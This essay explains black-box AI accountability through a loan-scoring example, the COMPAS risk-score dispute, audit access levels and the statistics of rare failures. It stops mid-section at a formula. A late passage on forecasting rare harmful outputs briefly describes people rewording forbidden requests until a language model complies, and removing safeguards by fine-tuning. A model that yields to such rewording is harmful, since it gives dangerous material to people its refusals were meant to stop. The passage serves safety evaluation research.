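# Black-Box AI Systems and the Questions of How They Work, How They Were Evaluated and How They Will Be Used

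## What a black box is and which three questions it raises

A black-box AI system is one whose inner workings are unknown or unintelligible to the person who has to judge it. That person can reason only from what goes in and what comes out. The term covers the scoring programs that courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices use to sort people, as well as large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An accountable developer or user of any such system should be able to answer three questions: how does it work, how was it evaluated, and how will it be used?

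### A model that scores loan applications

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. An older kind of program would apply rules that an employee wrote down, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". In machine learning, a training procedure instead takes records of past loans, each labeled "repaid" or "defaulted", and finds a pattern that links the borrowers' details to the labels.

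What comes out of training is a model, which is at bottom a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The bank's model might look like this:

z = −2.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 2.5 × (debt as a share of yearly income) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The bottom line converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. The four numbers −2.0, 0.8, 2.5 and −0.1 are the model's parameters, also called weights. They were set by a training procedure, not by anyone at the bank. The procedure began with arbitrary values, compared the predicted risks with what the borrowers in the records did, shifted each number a little in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this many times. An applicant with no missed payments, debts worth 40 percent of a year's income and five years in the same job gets z = −1.5, a risk of about 18 percent. With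 two missed payments, the same applicant gets about 52 percent. If the bank refuses everyone above 20 percent, it refuses this applicant because of the two missed payments.

A large language model also runs on parameters set during training, though it has billions of them. Its initial training needs no hand-written labels, because the next word in the text serves as the label. The training procedure hides that word and checks the model's prediction against it.

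The bank should not use all its records for training. Of 10,000 past loans, it might train the model on 8,000, the training set, and hold back 2,000 as a test set. A model with enough parameters can fit the quirks of the records it trained on and then do badly with new applicants, so a good score on the training set proves little. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters" and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. It also defines validation data, which developers use to tune the settings that training doesn't change. A developer who repeatedly checks the model against the test set and adjusts it each time is using the test set as validation data.

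### Secret, or too complicated

In *The Black Box Society*, a book about search engines, finance and the scoring of people, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) pointed out that "black box" has two everyday meanings. It can mean a recording device, like the ones in planes and cars, or a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without knowing how one becomes the other. He thought we face both at once, because companies record us ever more closely and we have little idea what happens to the records. One of his examples was the credit score. A bad one may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never understand exactly how the scoring company calculated it.

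AI researchers use "black box" to mean a system whose workings are opaque, but they apply the term to two quite different situations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary.

The loan model can be a black box in either sense. If a software vendor sells the bank scores but keeps the formula above secret, the bank can't see how the scores are calculated, though anyone shown the formula could follow it within minutes. If the bank then replaces the formula with a neural network that combines two hundred details of each applicant's account history using fifty million parameters, it could publish every parameter and the applicant still wouldn't understand how the network works. Disclosure only removes secrecy, so dealing with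 complexity requires a simpler model or research into what the network computes. Commercial chatbots are usually both secret and complex.

Pasquale judged that secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies, while Rudin counts deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a typical black box of the kind that is too complicated to understand. Pasquale was writing about search rankings and social media feeds, and his judgement applies poorly to language models. Anyone can download the parameters of some language models, but the parameters alone are not enough to understand why a model produces its outputs.

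Whether a system is a black box also depends on who is looking at it. The vendor's engineers can read the four-number formula, but the bank that rents the scores cannot, and the applicant may not know that a score exists.

### What a full answer contains

A full answer to the question of how the model works lists its inputs, including any produced by another model, such as a score bought from a credit bureau. It describes how the computation combines them. It also defines the output, because "risk of default" might mean missing one payment in the first year or never repaying the loan. For a single refused applicant, it should identify which inputs produced the refusal. Rudin cautions that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, not how the world works. A reader can learn from the 0.8 in the formula that missed payments raise the computed risk, but not whether they cause defaults.

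The question of how someone evaluated the model asks for the evaluation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". For a language model this takes in which test items the evaluators include, how they word the prompts, how they query the model and how they score what comes back. For the loan model a full answer would cover at least the following:

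- which past loans the testers used, and from which years and regions
- what they counted as a default
- the measure they report, and the cut-off at which a risk becomes a refusal
- what they compared the model with, for instance the bank's old rules or its loan officers
- how many versions they tried before the one whose result they publish
- who ran the test, and whether that person gains from a good result

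Leaving out any of these can make a figure useless. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a program that approves every applicant is right 95 percent of the time. The bank's records also include only people who received loans, so nobody knows whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and no calculation on the test set will reveal this gap.

The question of how people will use the model is about its deployment context, meaning where it will be used, on whom, by whom and with what powers. Part of this is covered by the term "intended purpose" in the European Commission's text of the AI Act. It means the use the provider intends for the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use" set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also distinguishes the provider, who develops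 a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. The vendor of the loan model and the bank may therefore each know only part of the answer. The vendor knows that it built the score for car loans to salaried workers, while the bank knows whether it applies the score to farmers with seasonal incomes, whether loan officers may overrule a refusal and ever do, and whether refused applicants learn the reason and can contest it.

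### Why one answer does not supply the others

If the bank publishes its formula in full, people can see how it calculates risk. But the formula's four numbers don't show whether about eighteen out of a hundred applicants with a predicted risk of 18 percent default, so checking that requires repayment records.

Suppose instead that the formula stays secret and independent testers find that its predictions closely match the 2,000 held-back loans. This is good evidence about borrowers like those in the records, but it doesn't show what the predictions depend on. A model that relied on the applicant's postcode, and through it on ethnicity, might match the records just as well. The test also doesn't reveal that the vendor has begun selling the scores to landlords, who use them to choose tenants. If the bank promises human review of every refusal, it has described a safeguard, but the reviewing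 officer still needs to know whether the score is reliable.

The three questions can be answered separately, which helps when one of them has no answer. A developer who cannot explain a network's inner workings can still publish its tests and say where nobody should use it. In a 2016 post for the LSE Media Policy Project, a blog at the London School of Economics, Pasquale argued that even if algorithms "transcend all understanding", people can inspect the data that go into them, restrict the contexts of their use and demand outputs that avoid disparate impacts (disproportionate harm to particular groups).

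The answers are related, though. A test result holds only for conditions that resemble the test, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to imitate the conditions of real use as far as is practical. Knowing how a system works can also expose a fault that testing misses. The loan formula, for example, subtracts 0.1 for every year in the current job, without limit, so forty years with one employer cancel out five missed payments. Anyone who reads the formula can spot this, but testing would miss it if the test set included no such applicant.

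### Who has asked these questions

Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, gave two subcommittees of the US House science committee a similar list of questions on 18 October 2023. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, Bender (2023) called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that muddies discussion and proposed saying "automation" instead. Her examples of automation include systems that help officials decide which loans to approve. She argued that changing the term makes it easier to ask seven questions: what is being automated; who is automating it and why; who benefits; how well the automation works in the use case being considered; who is harmed and what recourse they need; who is accountable for how the system functions; and which existing regulations already apply.

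Most of Bender's list concerns use. The item on how well the automation works concerns both evaluation and use, because "accurate" means little unless the task is specified. None of the seven items covers how the system turns an input into an output. Bender did want developers to disclose their training data and the resulting performance, and she insisted that some person or organisation must answer for every output, because a computer program cannot take responsibility. Questions about construction are more explicit in GeekWire's account of *The AI Con*, the book she later wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They include how the makers built the tool, how they evaluated it, and whether that evaluation truly models the task.

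The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann and the data journalist Ari Sen give reporters similar advice in the Columbia Journalism Review article *How to report better on artificial intelligence*. They tell reporters to begin by asking how much training data there is, what kind it is, and whether it represents the people on whom the model will be used. They give the example of Amazon, whose researchers abandoned a model for filtering résumés in 2017 after finding that it discriminated against women. The researchers had trained it on the résumés of past hires, who were mostly men.

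When a company advertises "95 percent accuracy", the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) advises reporters to find out whether the figure comes only from a held-back part of the original data or also from realistic cases. It also wants them to ask which measure the company chose and which kind of error is worse. In cancer screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary test, while a miss can leave a treatable tumour in place. CJR warns of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health technology company Epic released in 2016. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised. CJR ranks the effect on people above everything else, and advises reporters to talk to those who use a tool or are affected by its results.

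Like Bender's testimony, this advice barely covers internal computation, perhaps because outsiders have little hope of checking it. A reporter can ask for a test report or visit a welfare office without being able to read a system's parameters.

### Four kinds of access

How far an outsider gets with any of the three questions depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), who make the case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds:

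- Black-box access allows someone to choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. It serves evaluation above all: a tester could submit pairs of invented loan applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the results.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some of a network's internal activity or the probabilities behind its outputs. It sharpens evaluation and gives some clues to the mechanism.
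- White-box access opens the whole model, with its parameters and internal activity, and includes permission to modify it by further training, known as fine-tuning. This is the main route to the mechanism, and it also permits more searching tests.
- Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built the system and how people deploy it, such as training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. It helps with the evaluation protocol and the deployment context.

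*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, and that outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An auditor with every parameter of the loan model could not learn from them that landlords were buying the scores.

Authors define these levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* also treats a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, as grey-box material, but in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) it can come with black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, differs most from the others.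 It defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, prompts and records without the model's parameters, and its definition of white-box access also includes the training data. Readers therefore learn very little from a phrase like "grey-box audit" until the auditors list what they had access to.

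## Why AI systems stay closed to outsiders

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016): deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and form of machine learning itself. A fourth is that a supplier often holds the evidence an organisation needs to give people the explanations it owes them. This matters more as organisations buy AI systems instead of building them.

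### Four sources of opacity

Disclosure ends secrecy, whether it is made to the public or only to an inspector who promises confidentiality. Using a simpler model does not end secrecy, because a vendor can withhold a short formula as easily as a neural network.

Most loan applicants, judges and welfare officers have no training in code or statistics, so even a published formula is opaque to them. Burrell proposed wider education in computing as a remedy. Giving people access to an expert is quicker, but an expert can't read what a company withholds.

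Burrell illustrated the opacity of machine learning with a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits. The programmer of a spam filter can explain every line of the training procedure but may be unable to say why the trained model classifies a particular message as spam. The classification depends on many weights acting together, and training does not set those weights to be understandable to people. Neither education nor disclosure helps much, so the remedy is still to use a simpler model or to research how the network works.

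An AI system can be hard to explain when its parts come from different companies. Suppose a bank rents a credit score from a vendor, which uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements. A refused applicant asks the bank for the reason. The bank knows the score and the cut-off, the vendor knows the formula, and only the third company knows how it trained the language model, which it may replace without telling the bank. Even an honest bank may therefore be unable to answer. A contract would help if it required each supplier to share test results, announce changes and answer questions about individual cases, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get those terms.

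### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known dispute over a secret score concerns COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe (now equivant) built it to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. Staff enter details from a person's criminal file and an interview, and the program returns risk scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.

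Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high COMPAS scores on all three scales. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check whether a secret calculation was accurate.

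The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) without a dissent. It reasoned that Loomis could dispute the scores and check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, one of which listed twelve earlier arrests. It also accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

But the court limited what judges may do with the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions:

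- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

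The court's argument about the 21 answers is weakened because someone who checks them still doesn't know how the program uses them. This mattered in Loomis's case because the trial judge may have counted the same arrests twice. He said the score "reinforced" what he had concluded from Loomis's history and offences, but according to Northpointe's own guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that a judge who doesn't know how many points a defendant gets for age or past crimes can't sensibly adjust the score for something outside the database, such as a new drug treatment program.

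Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked, but "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, which the court refused over her dissent. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said it treats gender as a risk factor, while the state said it only compares each person with others of the same gender. The state's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, so the problem came from the state's reliance on an outside supplier as well as from secrecy.

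### What ProPublica inferred from the scores

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tried to evaluate COMPAS without access to its formula. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to court and jail records, counting a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

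The errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score in a statistical model that adjusted for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender.

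In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. According to ProPublica's summary, the company argued that the score predicts equally well for black and white people. ProPublica's own figures support this, because about 60 percent of people rated higher risk went on to commit new crimes, whether they were black or white.

Both sets of figures can be right. In this invented example, group A reoffends more often than group B:

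| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated higher risk | 60 | 30 |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffend | 36 of 60 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 24 of 50 (48%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 14 of 50 (28%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

A higher rating indicates the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, yet people in group A who would never reoffend are far more likely to receive one. Black defendants in the Broward data had a higher measured rate of reoffending. Publishing the COMPAS formula wouldn't settle which of these two likelihoods should be equal across groups, because people disagree about what is fair.

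### How outsiders misjudged the role of age

Whether COMPAS depends on race once age and criminal record are taken into account is a different matter, and here secrecy did real damage. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, started from an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. It gives the violent-crime score as a sum in which each input has its own unpublished weight w:

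score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

If this is correct, the score falls by the same amount with every year of age. To test this, the researchers looked for people who had been arrested for the first time and seemed to have no other risk factors. For these people, current age and age at first arrest are the same, and everything else in the sum should be at its minimum, so on a chart of scores against age, their scores should form a straight line along the lower edge of the data.

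The bottom edge was curved. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw score for general reoffending, which the guide also seemed to describe as linear, falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Ten years of ageing thus lower the score more than twice as much in a person's twenties as in their fifties.

This matters for race because black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, and a statistical model that gets the effect of age wrong may attribute part of it to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve and tried to predict what remained of the general score, adding race barely helped. With one method, it reduced the typical error from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS has at most a weak dependence on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica was wrong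 to assume a straight-line effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues' criticism doesn't quite fit ProPublica's published results, which sort defendants into age bands (under 25, over 45 and those in between) rather than fitting a straight line for age. Bands that wide could still miss much of the curve in how scores change with age, so a weaker version of the criticism still applies. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, some of which may be proxies for race or poverty. They said that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses.

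In a reply quoted in Rudin and colleagues' 2020 rejoinder, Northpointe said the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. This nearly confirms that the effect of age is curved. Rudin and colleagues answered that the informal description was an equation. Anyone who relied on it would have made the same mistake, and no outsider could have corrected them because the formula was secret.

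### A model with two inputs

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, tested whether COMPAS's secret formula was better than a very simple one. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), they used the Broward data to build a model with only two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was correct in 66.8 percent of cases, and COMPAS in 65.4 percent. These percentages cover everyone scored, while ProPublica's 60 percent covers only people rated higher risk.

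equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of the 137 items identify a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company had a point. Rudin and colleagues had used the same number in 2018. They changed it to "up to 137" in the published version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, and their rejoinder put the violent-crime score at no more than 26. Outside experts could not reliably say how many inputs the program had.

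The company also complained that the study lacked an independent validation sample. Dressel and Farid tested their model on defendants they hadn't used to build it, but these came from the same county, which gave the simple model an advantage over COMPAS. Still, Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case cites a 2014 study of parole by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. Equal accuracy makes it hard to argue that the secret formula contains predictive knowledge the public couldn't get elsewhere, although it doesn't show that COMPAS works like these simple models, which may rate different people as high risk.

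### How Wisconsin uses COMPAS now

The Broward figures describe people scored more than a decade ago, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current scores are. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections reported for the 2025 fiscal year that it still assesses people with COMPAS from intake onwards, and that the result influences which programs they enter and how staff supervise them. The department describes these purposes on its *COMPAS* page but does not explain there how the program calculates a score.

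Northpointe said in 2020 that every agency using its tools "already has full access" to the variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that "agency" does not include the person being scored. Under the Loomis ruling, that person learns from the pre-sentence report only that the calculation is proprietary.

### Whether Nate had a working model

The US case over Nate, a shopping app, is about whether a working AI system existed at all, whereas everyone in the COMPAS dispute agreed that a program calculated the scores. In April 2025 the Justice Department announced a criminal indictment of Nate's founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, and the Securities and Exchange Commission filed a parallel civil complaint. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), the authorities allege that false statements about Nate's AI helped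 the company raise about $42 million. "AI washing" means exaggerating what a company's AI can do.

Saniger allegedly told investors that the app's AI could complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Prosecutors say that hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand, and Fortune also mentions workers in Romania (Morris, 2025). The US Department of Justice (2025) said that the charges were only accusations and that Saniger was presumed innocent.

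Investors who used the app would have seen their orders arrive whether or not the AI worked. A copy of the source code might not have helped them either, because a company can own software it hardly uses. They needed to know how many orders the software had completed without human help, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboards and described the automation rates as trade secrets.

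### Reasons for secrecy

Trade secrecy does have a legitimate purpose. Companies invest in research partly because competitors can't immediately copy the results, and Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe put years of work into COMPAS. But they argue that courts don't need to accept secrecy to get such models, because academics build equally accurate ones and give them away. They also reported in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publication. The case for secrecy is stronger for a large language model that was very expensive to train, since anyone who obtains the parameters has the product. But it justifies much less secrecy than companies tend to claim, because a bank can learn how often a model fails, and for whom, without being able to copy it.

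Companies and agencies also worry about gaming, where people who know the rules change their behaviour just enough to get a better result. This is a serious concern for spam filters and fraud detection, because spammers can test and reword their messages repeatedly. It is much less serious when the inputs are facts that people can't change. A defendant who has read the formula still can't change their age or erase an arrest. The COMPAS questionnaire also includes a question about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. People could shade their answer, but they can probably guess which answer looks better without seeing the weights. If a score is that easy to manipulate, its users have reason to doubt it even when the formula is secret.

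Security is a better reason to withhold a model's parameters from the public. An attacker who has a language model's parameters can search systematically for inputs that defeat its safeguards, or remove the safeguards by further training. A vetted auditor working on the developer's premises poses much less of a risk, so security alone can't justify refusing every kind of inspection. The security concern hardly applies to a formula that adds up a few facts about a defendant.

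One reason to keep AI systems closed is to protect the privacy of the people in their data. The COMPAS questionnaire covers such things as whether someone's mother was ever arrested, and publishing the answers would harm people who never agreed to it. Large language models can also reproduce passages from their training text, so releasing their parameters may expose personal details. Neither concern justifies hiding the weights of a short formula, which contain nobody's answers. Rudin and colleagues noted that the usual priorities were reversed in Broward County, where defendants' names and criminal records were public but the calculation that affected their freedom was secret.

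### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Opponents of secrecy often demand the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts can't always predict what complicated code will do. In machine learning, the code alone doesn't contain the decision rule, which depends on the training data. An agency may also run a different program from the one it publishes.

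They proposed that an agency instead prove it followed its own rules. Before making any decisions, the agency would publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that hides the rule but prevents the agency from later swapping in a different one. With each decision, it would issue a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data. Anyone could check the proof without learning the rule or the data. For a lottery, such as the one the United States uses to allocate some visas, the agency could also commit to its source of random numbers, so that nobody could redraw until a favoured applicant won.

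The method shows only that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. The rule may still be inaccurate or unjust, so someone has to examine its effects too. The agency also has to design the system for such proofs from the start, and they take more computing power to produce as the computation grows.

Rudin and colleagues describe two cases that fit the argument well. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a scoring system that was open and very simple. The system rated him as less dangerous than he was, a court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. Reading the code would not have revealed the error. In the other case, Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form and couldn't prove that the mistake had changed his score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that defendants need to see the scoring formula. Rodríguez could have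 done without the formula if the authorities had corrected the answer, run the program again and shown him both scores.

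## What testing inputs and outputs can show

Rerunning COMPAS with Rodríguez's answer corrected would have required only black-box access. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, who study AI auditing, treat this access as the minimum an auditor needs. Some philosophers argue that good enough testing can justify relying on a system that nobody understands.

### Aspirin, lithium and the case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in a 2019 essay. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases doctors relied on evidence that patients benefited.

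Theories about mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than those in the comparison group.

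London concluded that a diagnostic system's accuracy relative to the available alternatives must be a central concern. A readable model that misses more disease harms patients, and he considered a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for that harm.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a more general version in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may still trust the result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives correct results most of the time. Scientists can gather evidence of reliability by comparing outputs with measurements, checking that small changes in the assumptions don't overturn the result, looking at the record of similar simulations, and consulting experts.

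John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) whether people hold machines to a double standard. Banks employ loan officers who can give a reason for refusing a loan but can't describe what happened in their brains, and who may have thought of the reason afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues think we should expect roughly the same kind of reasons from machines as we accept from each other, rather than a complete account of the computation.

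Human brains are also black boxes, but a court can question a loan officer under oath, and his prejudices affect only the applicants he sees. One faulty model can refuse people at every branch of the bank. Models are also much easier to test. A tester can submit the same application a thousand times with only the postcode changed, which a loan officer would notice. It seems reasonable to expect more of models where testing can reveal more about them.

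Human supervision also matters. A doctor who prescribes lithium, for example, monitors the patient and can stop the treatment. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments for and against explainability in medicine, found a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

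### What a clean test run leaves open

How far the argument from reliability goes depends on how much reliability testers can establish. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failures at all is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

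p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95 percent upper bound. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3 percent. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses but would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests haven't shown that.

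The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as testing continues. Three million tests without a failure are needed to lower it to one in a million, and a single failure in the first 1,000 tests raises it from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

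The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 patients will have it. This is why regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Testers who reword ten questions a hundred times each have run 1,000 tests, but they may have learned little more than they would have from ten. Real users may bring cases unlike any in the test set. Some will look for failures on purpose, and a person who rewords a forbidden request until the model complies is not choosing requests at random. If the developer updates the model, the old results are for a different version. Testers must also notice each failure, which they won't do if the answer key is wrong.

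OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that, in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company added this caution six days after publishing the document.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Testers can learn more from a test that finds no failures if they measure how likely each query was to cause one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a single reply to a query shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending the same query many times. Reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful reply is quicker,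 but requires grey-box access.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries, and Jones and colleagues found a regularity in how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. Write its elicitation probability as 10^(−k), so that a smaller k means a more dangerous query. Each time the number of queries increases tenfold, k shrinks by about the same factor. The figures in this example are invented:

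| Number of queries | k for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 3.4 | about 4 in 10,000 |

Here k falls by a quarter at each step. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They plot these against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. The use of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples.

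To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time. The share rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten.

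A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Jones and colleagues' method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Those results concern the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas. In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, the researchers repeatedly sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. There, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

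This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but hardly enough to certify that none will. The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked covered three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses covers six. They expect the line to continue but haven't shown that it does. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so their method addresses the small size of a test set but not the problem of unrepresentative tests. Nor does it cover an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

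### Equal scores, different mechanisms

Two models can have the same test score and still work differently, as with the loan model that relies on postcodes instead of missed payments. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens often. They called the problem underspecification, because a developer's data and tests are compatible with many different models, and chance can decide which one training produces.

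D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting networks scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data, but their scores varied more when conditions changed. For example, networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about equally well on standard test photographs, but their performance varied much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Those networks are old now, but the logic still applies, because a test can distinguish two models only if it includes cases on which they differ.

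In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the true mechanism is known. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun, producing 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems not seen in training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

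Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

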